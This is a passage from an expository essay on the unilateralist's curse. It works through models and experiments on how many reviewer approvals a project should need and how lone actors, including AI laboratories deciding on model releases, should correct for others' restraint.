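In the FDA's most famous refusal, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the US market because the company hadn't tested it adequately. But her decision applied only to sales, and the law at the time let companies distribute experimental drugs with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took these tablets early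 in pregnancy, though Kelsey's decision prevented a much larger disaster.

A veto is also weaker if applicants can take a project to a new reviewer after each refusal. If one approval is enough, a harmful project worth −1 has a 57.8% chance of approval within five attempts.

Projects can also move to another country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws may only create a new situation in which any one nation can let a project go ahead, and the nation with the highest opinion of it is the most likely to do so. How much this matters depends on whether the project's effects stay in the country that allows it. If Britain approves a drug that the United States refuses, most American patients still go without it, so the American veto largely works, whether or not it was wise. A veto is much less effective against something that can spread across borders, such as wild rabbits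 or a published AI model.

Suppose ten countries each have one regulator, and approval in any country exposes the whole world to the effects. A harmful project worth −1 will go ahead somewhere 82.2% of the time. If each country instead required all five of its reviewers to agree, the harmful project would go ahead somewhere only about once in 1,000 cases, while a good project worth +1 would go ahead somewhere 99.6% of the time. These figures assume that all fifty reviewers err independently, which is unlikely if they are reading the same evidence.

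## How many approvals a project should need

A panel of five reviewers could require anywhere from one approval, which lets any reviewer approve a project alone, to five, which lets any reviewer block it. The best number depends on how many of the projects are good, how much harm results from approving a bad project or blocking a good one, and how often the reviewers are wrong.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz built a simple model of this choice in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). A share α of projects is good, and each good project gains x₁. The rest are bad, and each loses x₂. A reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a smaller probability p₂. The reviewers make their mistakes independently and tell each other only yes or no.

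### When two reviewers disagree

If either of two reviewers can approve a project alone, a good one goes ahead unless both reject it, so its chance is p₁(2 − p₁). If both must approve it, its chance is p₁². The difference is 2p₁(1 − p₁), which is also the chance that the two reviewers disagree about a good project. For a bad project the difference is 2p₂(1 − p₂). Letting either reviewer approve is therefore better than requiring both when

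αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂)

The two rules give the same result when the reviewers agree. They differ only when one reviewer approves a project and the other rejects it, so the inequality tests whether those projects are worth having on average.

Suppose half of all projects are good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. If two cautious reviewers each approve 60% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, they will disagree about 48% of the good projects and 9.5% of the bad ones. The projects they disagree about are usually good, so one approval should be enough. If two lenient reviewers each approve 95% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, they will disagree about 9.5% of the good projects and 48% of the bad ones. The projects they disagree about are usually bad, so a project should need both approvals.

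### Five reviewers

Larger panels work the same way. Suppose five reviewers like those in the earlier examples judge projects worth either +1 or −1, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer is right 84.1% of the time, so p₁ is 0.841 and p₂ is 0.159.

Let R be the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones, if every project went ahead without review:

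R = (1 − α)x₂ / αx₁

If half the projects are good and the stakes are equal, R is 1. If the stakes are equal but only one in ten projects is good, R is 9. R is also 9 if half the projects are good but a bad project's harm is nine times a good project's benefit.

Before the review, the odds that a project is good are α to 1 − α. A reviewer is 5.3 times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one (0.841 divided by 0.159), so each approval multiplies those odds by 5.3. Each rejection divides them by 5.3. An approval and a rejection cancel out, which leaves only the net number of approvals, m. The project is worth launching if

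5.3^m > R

A vote of three to two gives a net approval of 1 and multiplies the odds by 5.3. Four to one gives 3 and multiplies them by about 149, and five to none gives 5 and multiplies them by about 4,190. Each vote is enough as long as R is below its multiplier.

| Approvals required | Best when R is between | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1/4,190 and 1/149 | 99.99% | 57.8% |
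| Two | 1/149 and 1/5.3 | 99.7% | 18.1% |
| Three (a majority) | 1/5.3 and 5.3 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Four | 5.3 and 149 | 81.9% | 0.28% |
| All five | 149 and 4,190 | 42.2% | 0.01% |

If R is above 4,190, the panel should approve nothing, because even five approvals aren't enough evidence. If R is below 1/4,190, it should approve everything. In both cases the review is a waste of time, since no verdict could change the decision.

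*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves that a majority is best when R is 1 and reviewers are equally prone to both errors. The table shows that a majority is still best when launching a bad project is moderately worse than missing a good one. If half the projects are good, a panel that considers a bad launch three times as bad as a missed opportunity still needs only three approvals out of five. But when R is 100, a majority vote would lose about three times as much on bad projects as it gained on good ones. Approving nothing would be better, and requiring four approvals would be better still.

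### Votes about facts and votes about interests

Weitzman (2015), *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, derives a different rule from a three-to-one ratio. It considers countries that want different amounts of solar geoengineering, and assumes that each country loses more from an excess than from an equal shortfall. If an excess is three times as bad, the best rule is to require a three-quarters majority for any increase, which means four out of five equal voters.

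The rules differ because the votes carry different information. In Weitzman's model, each country knows what it wants, and the vote counts how many gain and how many lose. If three-quarters of the voters gain 1 each and the other quarter lose 3 each, the total is zero, so a proposal with these stakes needs more than three-quarters support to produce a net benefit. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the reviewers all want the same thing, and each vote is evidence about whether the project is good. If three competent reviewers say it is good and two say it is bad, the odds that it is good increase by a factor of 5.3, which outweighs a threefold difference in stakes.

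Real panels often mix the two kinds of disagreement. A vote on whether to build a dam may reflect both what engineers think about its safety and what residents think about losing their homes. The thresholds in the table apply only to the first kind, such as disagreement about the dam's safety.

### Margins and proportions

Institutions usually write their voting rules as proportions, such as two-thirds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, argues that for questions of fact this is a mistake. If reviewers are equally reliable on good and bad projects, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin between yes and no votes. A vote of 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, so in theory it is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12.

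With the reviewers in the table and an R of 100, a project needs a margin of at least 3. That means four to one on a panel of five, six to three on a panel of nine, and 51 to 48 on a panel of 99. Requiring a fixed proportion of approvals can work badly on large panels. Suppose 99 reviewers are each right 60% of the time and the rule requires two-thirds of them to approve. On average only 60% will approve a good project, so about nine out of ten good projects will be rejected.

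List's result is correct within the model, but a close vote in a large group should make people doubt the model. If a thousand independent reviewers were each right 84.1% of the time, about 841 would vote the same way. A vote of 507 to 493 would be almost impossible, so the reviewers more likely know very little about this particular project.

### Biased reviewers

Margins no longer settle the matter when reviewers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a formula that covers this case. With n reviewers, the best number of approvals is the smallest whole number greater than

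[ln R + n ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))] / ln[p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))]

The panel should approve nothing if the result is above n, and everything if it is below zero. If reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the number of approvals needed is half the panel plus an amount that depends on R, so adding two reviewers raises it by one.

The five overcautious reviewers in the previous section each underrate every project by 1.2, so a majority vote blocks a good project about 65% of the time. Each reviewer approves 42.1% of good projects but only 1.4% of bad ones, so an approval from any of them is strong evidence that a project is good. If R is 1, the formula requires only one approval, which creates a launch situation. That is dangerous when reviewers are unbiased, but it is the best arrangement for these five, passing 93.5% of good projects and 6.8% of bad ones.

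This works only if whoever sets the rule knows about the bias and the reviewers don't change their behavior in response to the rule. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) considers reviewers who choose how strict to be. A reviewer whose approval is final will demand better evidence than one who knows that somebody else will check. In one version of the model, with equal stakes and errors spread evenly over a fixed range, letting either of two reviewers approve is better when fewer than half of projects are good. If error rates were instead fixed and equal in both directions, it would be better when more than half are good. The result reverses because each reviewer becomes strict enough to reject every bad project, so a second reviewer only gives good projects another chance.

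Real people probably adjust less than that. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants who could each trigger an event usually acted too readily, so it would be risky to let anyone launch a project and rely on them to become stricter. Panels that require unanimity risk the opposite adjustment, since a reviewer who expects four others to catch any problem may read the proposal less carefully.

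A developer can adjust a machine reviewer more directly than a human one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, points out that designers can specify how the machine should err. A panel of lenient people could therefore add a strict machine, although strictness would not help with dangers the machine can't detect.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

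The large numbers in the table depend on the reviewers judging independently. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds by 4,190 only because five independent reviewers would almost never all approve a bad project.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five reviewers are relying on the same misleading report and will approve any project. A bad project then has about a 1% chance of unanimous approval, instead of 0.01%, and a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only about 42. A four-to-one vote would be better evidence. It still multiplies the odds by 149, because the dissent shows that the reviewers weren't all following the same report. No verdict from these five could therefore justify a project with an R of 1,000.

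A panel can protect independence by collecting verdicts before the reviewers talk. Sah notes that people who discuss how to interpret data tend to shift their interpretations toward the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming. But in *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. Giving every reviewer the best available study makes each of them more accurate, but if the study is wrong, they will all be wrong.

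Panels of AI reviewers are especially prone to this problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that seemingly separate agents may share an underlying model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's model to AI committees that check claims, solutions or code. For such a committee, the correlation between members' errors on bad proposals matters most, because it allows a bad proposal to collect a full set of approvals.

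### Mixed systems

Many real systems combine the two extremes. Suppose five separate bodies each have two reviewers who must both approve, and approval by any one body is enough. A single body passes 70.8% of good projects and 2.5% of bad ones. The chance that at least one of the five approves is

1 − (1 − p²)⁵

where p is the chance that a single reviewer approves. This comes to 99.8% for good projects and 12.0% for bad ones. One reviewer deciding alone would pass 84.1% and 15.9%, so the mixed system is better on both counts.

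Using five pairs, where a project goes ahead if both members of any pair approve it, is also better than either extreme with the same ten people, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If any of the ten could approve alone, 82.2% of bad projects would go ahead, and if all ten had to agree, only 17.8% of good ones would. Requiring both members of a pair to agree stops most bad projects, and having five pairs gives a good project several chances to be approved.

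A single vote among all ten reviewers would do better still. If that vote required five approvals, 99.8% of good projects would pass but only 1.3% of bad ones. Separate bodies lose information because the result doesn't depend only on the total number of approvals. A project with five approvals, one from each body, fails, while a project with only two passes if both come from the same body.

Separate bodies can still be worth having, since they don't need to coordinate and may require less work. If a project moves from one two-person body to the next until one approves it, and each body's second reviewer reads only what the first has approved, a good project takes 2.6 reviews on average and a bad one 5.5. A single vote by ten reviewers always takes ten reviews.

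Sah and Stiglitz show that adding more levels of this kind eventually gives perfect screening, but the number of reviewers needed rises quickly. Replacing each of the ten reviewers with another ten-person system would take a hundred people and still let through 7.0% of bad projects, while a majority vote of five people lets through 3.1%.

The mixed system works better when reviewers judge independently, both within each pair and between pairs. Within a pair, the second reviewer can then catch the first one's mistakes. If the two always made the same mistake, each pair would be no better than one person, and the five pairs would pass 57.8% of bad projects. Independence between pairs means that a project rejected by one pair may still be approved by another. If all five pairs always reached the same verdict, the system would pass only 70.8% of good projects, the same as a single pair.

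Separate national laws form a mixed system for any project whose effects cross borders, as in the earlier example of ten countries with five reviewers each. Nobody chose the number of countries with this in mind. If fifty countries each required approval from two independent reviewers, 72% of bad projects would go ahead somewhere. If each required approval from four, the figure would be 3.1%, and a good project would still almost certainly go ahead somewhere.

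But requiring four approvals would be a poor rule for projects that affect only one country, because each country would lose half of its good ones. A country could reasonably be stricter about projects that affect everyone than about those that affect only its own people. Sah and Stiglitz make the related point that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organization's decision affects others.

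### Undoing, retrying and waiting

The model treats every decision as final. In practice, some launches can end early and some refusals are temporary, and both possibilities change R.

Suppose half of projects are good, and a good one gains 100 while a bad one loses 100. Then R is 1, and a panel of five should require a majority, or three approvals. If the panel could detect a bad project and stop it after a tenth of the harm, a mistaken launch would lose only 10. R would fall to 0.1, and two approvals would be enough.

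Now suppose nobody can stop a bad project once it starts, but a good project that is refused can return next year and lose only 5 by waiting. If the later review approves it, the loss from a mistaken refusal falls from 100 to 5. R rises to 20, and the panel should require four approvals. The same project may therefore need different rules at different stages. Two approvals might be enough for a small trial that its organizers can shut down, while a release that nobody can recall, such as publishing an AI model's weights, might need four.

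The power of the most eager actor also depends on whether others can reverse its action. Weitzman notes that if they can do so freely, the result is anarchy with no defined outcome, as in the laboratory experiment where teams kept undoing each other's cooling. If nobody can reverse the action, the actor with the most extreme preference decides for everyone.

Strict approval rules do less harm when a rejected project can try again. Sah gives the example of Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected before one of them eventually published it. Sah suggests that unfamiliar projects are especially likely to be rejected in this way. When photocopying became feasible, almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. If a single company had controlled the industry, the idea might have gone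 unused.

If applicants can try again, each panel should be stricter than it would be if they had only one chance. Suppose a project can go to as many as five panels, each with five members, until one approves it. If each panel uses a majority vote, 14.6% of bad projects will eventually pass. If each requires four approvals, only 1.4% of bad projects will pass, along with 99.98% of good ones. Five chances under the stricter rule therefore let through fewer bad projects and more good ones than a single majority vote. This holds only if each panel is new, because repeated hearings before the same people with the same evidence add little.

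Extra reviewers can improve decisions, but they also add delays and expenses. Consider projects that are equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Perfect judgment would gain an average of 50 per project. One reviewer gains 34.1, while a majority vote gains 43.2 with three reviewers, 46.9 with five and 48.5 with seven. If each extra pair of reviewers causes delays and expenses worth 2, the panel should have five reviewers, because two more would add only 1.6.

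It also matters whether reviewers work at the same time or one after another. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee whose members all review a project at the same time causes the least delay, but every member must review every project. A chain of reviewers saves effort because the later ones see only what the earlier ones approved, but it takes the longest. Delay can destroy a project's value, for instance when a competitor wins the patent first.

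### Questions to ask about a decision

The answers to the first two questions below determine which error is the greater threat. The other four help set the number of approvals.

1. Who could launch the project alone? The count should include people who haven't shown any interest yet but have the means. If there is only one such actor, the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise.

2. Who could block it, and would their refusal hold? Departments that can each refuse count separately, and a veto counts for less if the applicant can go to another reviewer or another country.

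3. Is the project likely to be good, and how far could its value spread in either direction? A project with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 100 will probably turn out well, but its R is about 11, so a panel of five should require four approvals. A rough estimate of R is often enough, since the best rule for this panel is the same anywhere from 5.3 to 149.

4. How independent are the errors? It helps to ask each reviewer what evidence would have changed their verdict and where they got it. If all the answers lead back to one test, another approval adds little, and the money would be better spent on a second test.

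5. What can be undone, by whom, and how quickly? This applies to refusals as well as launches. A refusal may be permanent in practice if the researchers find other jobs or the funding expires.

6. Who is biased, and in which direction? Past decisions are an uneven guide, because approved projects leave results while an organization seldom learns how a rejected one would have turned out, as Sah notes. Giving reviewers old cases with known outcomes, with the names removed, would reveal more about both kinds of error than their record of approvals alone.

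## How an actor should decide when it cannot consult the others

A group can require three approvals out of five only if its members know who the others are and have agreed to vote. Often this isn't possible, because an actor may not know who else could launch the project, or may be unable to ask them without revealing the information they would be deciding whether to release. Bostrom and colleagues argue that an actor in this position can still correct for the curse by reasoning as if its own choice will decide the outcome.

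### Reasoning from the decisive case

The idea comes from bid shading in auctions. A careful bidder allows for the winner's curse by asking what an oil tract is probably worth *if this bid wins*, and lowers the offer in advance.

An actor that can launch a project alone should assume that nobody else will launch it, count the others' restraint as evidence against the project, and launch only if the project still looks good.

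A reviewer's veto changes the outcome only if every other reviewer approves the project. The reviewer should therefore assume that they all do, and block the project only if it still looks harmful given their approval.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate when an actor should launch a project in a simple case, where the true values of projects and the errors in each actor's estimate both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should launch if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should launch only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

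An actor whose own estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of about 0.27, because extreme estimates are usually partly due to luck. If the other actor's estimate was too low to launch, the expected value falls to zero. If the first actor's estimate is above 0.54, launching is worthwhile even if the other actor holds back.

If four actors use the threshold of 1, a harmful project worth −1 goes ahead 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% if each acts whenever its own estimate is positive. But they also miss a good project worth +1 about 6% of the time, instead of almost never. For four reviewers who can each veto, the threshold is −1, so a reviewer whose estimate is −0.7 should let the project through.

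Actors with poorer evidence should set a higher threshold. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead of 1, two actors should each act only if their own estimate is above 1.04, although a lone actor's threshold would still be zero.

### Why neither simple rule is stable

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends this reasoning by applying a jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) to scientists deciding whether to publish a paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each of n scientists has an independent private signal that is right with probability p. The scientists all want the same outcome, and publishing a bad paper is as bad as withholding a good one.

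Suppose everyone follows their own signal. A scientist with a favorable signal considers the decisive case, in which the other n − 1 have all stayed silent. They must all have had unfavorable signals. One of those cancels the scientist's own signal, leaving n − 2 against publication, so the probability that the paper is good is

1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)]

Suppose any scientist can publish alone and the others follow their own signals. A scientist whose signal favors publishing then changes the outcome only if every other signal opposes it. If signals are right 75% of the time and publishing is initially as likely to be good as bad, the chance that it is good in that case is 25% with three scientists and about 1 in 1.6 million with fifteen. The scientist should therefore stay silent, so following one's own signal is not an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody can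 gain by departing alone.

A policy of everyone always staying silent is not stable, because a scientist learns nothing from the silence of others who would stay silent whatever their signals. A scientist with a favorable signal is then back to a 75% chance that the paper is good, and should publish. If everyone reasons this way, they all follow their own signals again.

The way out is for scientists with favorable signals to publish only some of the time. Let x be the probability that they do. If the paper is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − px, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − (1 − p)x. A scientist is willing to randomize only if publishing and staying silent are equally good, which means that the others' silence must exactly cancel the favorable signal:

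p/(1 − p) = [(1 − (1 − p)x) / (1 − px)]^(n − 1)

Writing A for the (n − 1)th root of p/(1 − p), the solution is

x = (A − 1) / (pA − (1 − p))

With fifteen scientists whose signals are 75% accurate, a favorable signal multiplies the odds that the paper is good by 3. A scientist who gets one should publish about 14.5% of the time. At that rate, the silence of each of the other fourteen scientists divides the odds by about 1.08, and together their silences divide the odds by about 3, which cancels the effect of the favorable signal.

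| How the fifteen decide | Bad paper appears | Good paper never appears | Average rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Each publishes 14.5% of the time on a favorable signal | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

If the actors are rational, a harmful launch no longer becomes almost certain as their number grows. In this example, the chance of publishing a bad paper would level off at 42.3% as the number of scientists increased. But fifteen rational scientists still do worse than any one of them would alone. Together they have enough information to be right 98% of the time, but they can't use it without communicating.

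The essayist agrees in the comments that being rational is one way to follow the principle of conformity, but thinks expecting people to be rational is more realistic than Bostrom and colleagues do. The essay is, if anything, more pessimistic than their paper about how much this would achieve.

The results also depend on the stakes. If publishing a bad paper is twice as harmful as missing a good one, scientists with favorable signals should publish only 5.6% of the time. A bad paper is then published 19% of the time, and a good one is lost 52% of the time. If publishing a bad paper is more than three times as harmful, a single 75% signal doesn't justify publication even when the others' silence gives no information about the paper, so permanent silence is stable. None of the fifteen scientists would publish even if they all had favorable signals, which together would be overwhelming evidence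 that the paper is good.

### Strong and weak evidence

Much of the remaining error arises because the signals in this model are only favorable or unfavorable. A scientist who is barely persuaded looks the same as one with excellent evidence, so the group can reduce launches only by leaving some to chance. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) instead let the strength of each juror's evidence vary across a full range, and find that a unanimity rule is biased toward convicting the innocent only under certain conditions.

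The five actors from earlier sections have evidence of this kind. Suppose projects are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the actors' errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best common rule is for each actor to launch only if its estimate is above 1.14. Under this rule, 7.8% of bad projects go ahead and 5.3% of good ones are never launched. An actor deciding alone would make each mistake 15.9% of the time, so the extra actors help here. A majority vote would do better still, making each mistake 3.1% of the time.

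An actor that can tell strong evidence from weak should require very strong evidence before it acts, rather than toss a coin. How well this works depends on whether such evidence ever turns up. If a laboratory's safety tests can give only mild reassurance, its position is closer to that of the fifteen scientists.

### Identical actors

Both examples assume that everyone uses the same rule. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if the actors have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate, the best rule they can share is also an equilibrium. No actor can improve the outcome by being the only one to depart from it, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds.

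The proof relies on the group's expected result changing linearly with any one actor's probability of launching. If one of fifteen actors makes a small change, the effect is a fifteenth of what it would be if all fifteen made it. The shared rule is already the best one, so a small change by all of them wouldn't help, and neither would a small change by one. Because of the linearity, a large change by one actor wouldn't help either.

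If the best rule involves chance, the equilibrium is weak, meaning that one actor can depart from it without making matters worse. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists always follows their own signal, while each of the others publishes 14.5% of the time after a favorable signal. A bad paper now appears 55% of the time and a good one is lost 5% of the time, but the average error rate is still 30.2%. If three scientists always follow their own signals, bad papers appear 73% of the time and the average error rate rises to 36.7%. A scientist who ignores the rule can therefore correctly argue that one departure doesn't raise the average error rate, but that argument no longer holds when several scientists act on it.

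Armstrong also notes that the actors could probably do better if they had different roles. In the table, for example, having one scientist decide for all fifteen reduces the average rate of mistakes from 30.2% to 25%. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends both points to other games in which all the players share a payoff. It finds broad classes of games in which a shared rule that relies on chance is stable against one player's departure, but not against several players changing in different ways at once. Actors who can't communicate have difficulty taking different roles because nobody has told them which role is theirs.

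### Do people reason this way?

Research on juries covers the veto version of the curse, because each juror can veto a conviction that must be unanimous. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model shows that rational jurors may therefore vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence. Suppose there are twelve jurors, each juror's evidence is 75% accurate, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A juror with evidence of innocence should then vote to convict 82% of the time, and the jury convicts 17% of innocent defendants, compared with 11% for a jury of three. Requiring unanimity is meant to protect the innocent, but it can protect them less as the jury grows.

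Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, comparing unanimity with majority rule in groups of three or six. Individuals adjusted their votes roughly as the theory predicts, and many voted against their own evidence under unanimity. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, since one mistaken vote is enough to acquit under unanimity.

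*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher standard of proof, describes its results as part of a growing literature showing that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. This pattern is dangerous when any member of a group can launch a project alone. One stray decision is enough, so a group whose members are mostly careful may still launch too often.

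Auction experiments are less encouraging about individuals. In a common design, a buyer bids for something whose value only the seller knows, and the seller accepts only if the bid is high enough. Acceptance is therefore bad news about the value, much as the others' inaction is in a launch situation. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyzes three versions that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994:

| Version | Average bid | Bid if buyers ignore what acceptance reveals | Rational bid |
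|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring it leads to overbidding | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Ignoring it leads to underbidding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Ignoring it makes no difference | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Buyers bid too much or too little depending on which error the neglected information would have corrected, and bid about right when that information didn't matter. If they had simply been too eager, they would have bid too much in all three cases. This suggests that the same failure of reasoning could make people too ready to launch and too ready to veto.

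In *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) tested whether practice or discussion helps. In the easy version, a company was equally likely to be worth 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240 to its seller, and was worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. A computer accepted any bid at least as high as the seller's value. The best bid is 60, which earns 5.4 on average. A buyer who ignores the fact that an accepted bid means the company is worth no more than that to its seller will bid 90 and expect to earn 46.4, because the average company would be a bargain at that price. But a bid of 90 never wins the two most valuable companies, so it earns only 2.4 on average.

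People deciding alone made the best bid about 35% of the time, and were no better at the end of 26 rounds than at the start. In a harder version with 100 possible values, 70% of their early bids and 68% of their late ones could be expected to lose money. Casari and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier experiments with this kind of task and found that the mistake persisted even when participants received feedback or hints, were paid for good performance, or were unusually analytical.

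On the easy version, groups of three who could chat raised their share of best bids from 31% before they formed groups to 52% by the end. On the hard version, their share of near-best bids was 22% before and 18% at the end. When members disagreed, groups tended to choose the middle proposal rather than the best one. Discussion therefore helped when most people could already solve the problem, but a lone member who understood it often failed to persuade the others. Discussion may likewise fail to help a management team that has never considered the case in which its own choice decides the outcome.

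Experienced firms can do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding in US federal auctions. But bidders eventually learn what they bought, whereas a laboratory may decide only once whether to release a dangerous model.

### What an actor needs to know

To calculate the exact thresholds, an actor must know how many others could launch, how often projects of this kind are good, how large the errors are and whether they are independent, and what rule the others are using. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, because humans have limited computational ability and the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number. However, the actor doesn't need to know who the others are, and approximate answers can still help.

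Correcting the threshold still helps a good deal when actors misjudge how many of them there are. Suppose there are four actors, but each believes there are only two and so uses the threshold of 0.54. A project worth −1 then goes ahead 22.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% under the right threshold and 49.9% with no correction.

The average value of projects of this kind matters even to a lone actor. If that average is −1 instead of zero, a lone actor's threshold rises from zero to 1. With two actors, the threshold rises from 0.54 to 1.26.

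The rule the other actors follow can matter as much as how many of them there are. With two actors, the threshold of 0.54 applies when both use it. If the other actor would launch on any estimate above zero, its inaction is stronger evidence of harm, and the threshold rises to 0.84. If the other actor would never launch, its inaction provides no evidence, and the threshold falls to zero. A laboratory should therefore be more worried when an eager rival holds back than when a cautious one does.

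### A rough method for a laboratory

The leaders of an AI laboratory could first estimate how likely a release is to be beneficial, using only their own evidence. They could then list the other organizations able to make a similar release and ask how each would have behaved if the release were beneficial and if it were harmful.

Suppose the leaders think their release has a 90% chance of being good, or odds of 9 to 1. Two competitors have tested similar models and have not released them. The leaders think each competitor would release a good model 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A competitor is then three times as likely to hold back if the model is bad (60% compared with 20%), so each competitor's restraint divides the odds by 3. Together, they reduce the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance that the release is good.

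If the competitors hold back mainly to protect their sales, they might release a good model only 10% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. Their restraint then barely changes the odds, and the chance that the release is good stays at about 89%. A competitor's restraint also provides little evidence if it hasn't finished its tests, or if it relied on the same report as the laboratory and only interpreted it differently. The hardest part is finding out why others haven't acted, and leaders who want to launch will be tempted to choose the explanation that suits them. Writing down how they expect each competitor to behave before they estimate the final odds would make it harder for them to do so.

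Leaders who still want to proceed should be able to name something they know that the others don't, such as a test result no competitor has seen. Believing that they are more careful than the others is a much weaker reason, because the others probably believe the same about themselves.

Armstrong, in his 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, suggests that this effort matters most for large technology companies. They can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if it is popular, governments may be unable to withdraw it even if it harms many others. A smaller company needs to worry less because regulators are more likely to be able to correct its mistakes. He adds that a large company may still be right to launch, but shouldn't rely on its first judgment.

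A safety reviewer at an AI laboratory who can veto a release should decide as if every other reviewer has approved it. If the reviewer's objection is a general unease that the others have also considered, their approval is a reason to let the release go ahead. But if the reviewer has found a security flaw that nobody else has looked for, the others' approval is no evidence against it, and the reviewer should veto the release.

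## Sharing the decision, and what deference costs

An actor can correct for the curse on its own by raising its threshold, but actors who can reach one another can usually do better by deciding together. The principle of conformity allows both, because Bostrom and colleagues ask actors to act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's error, but don't specify how.

The table compares some methods for the five actors from earlier sections, when projects are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1.

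| How the five decide | Bad project goes ahead | Good project never launches |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One of them decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each launches only if its estimate is above 1.14 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

### Pooling, deferring and voting

Pooling the estimates works best because a vote discards information, counting an actor who is barely in favor as much as one who is certain. Sharing data and reasoning may even end the disagreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once their conclusions are common knowledge among them.

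Bostrom and colleagues don't expect this to happen often. Real people start from different assumptions, and many disagreements remain even after a thorough briefing. Discussion also takes time, and the need for secrecy may rule it out.

Another method is to defer to laws or customs that already discourage acting alone, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone deferred to them. In the early 2000s, two published studies raised fears that their findings could help someone develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, and to take outside advice before publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but an author rejected by one of these journals could expect similar screening at another. This method is easy to adopt because people already accept existing institutions, but some institutions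 are biased, and national laws don't bind other countries.

If no suitable institution exists, the actors can hold a majority vote and abide by it, which in the table cuts the chance of a wrongful launch from 57.8% to 3.1%. A bare majority isn't always the right threshold, because that depends on the stakes. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one extremely optimistic actor can't swing it. Suppose the five estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −1.0, −0.6 and +50. A group that relied on the average, about +9, would launch, but a vote would go four to one against.

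Rule consequentialism gives an outvoted actor one reason to abandon a project it still believes in. On this view, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Deferring to the vote is plausibly one of those rules, even though it will sometimes stop a good project. Bostrom and colleagues add that people with other moral views can accept the same rule as a practical guide to serving the common good.

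When no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and launch only if it thinks most of those able to launch would be in favor. The success of this approach depends on how well actors guess one another's views. Suppose actors who oppose the harmful project never launch it, and those who favor it but are in the minority each realize this 80% of the time. The project then goes ahead 16.5% of the time, about as often as if one actor decided for all. If they realize it only half the time, the project goes ahead 34% of the time.

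An actor that has only its own estimate to judge the others' views by will tend to imagine that they agree with it, so imagining their views won't change its decision. It needs other evidence, such as how the others have handled similar projects.

### Who gets a vote

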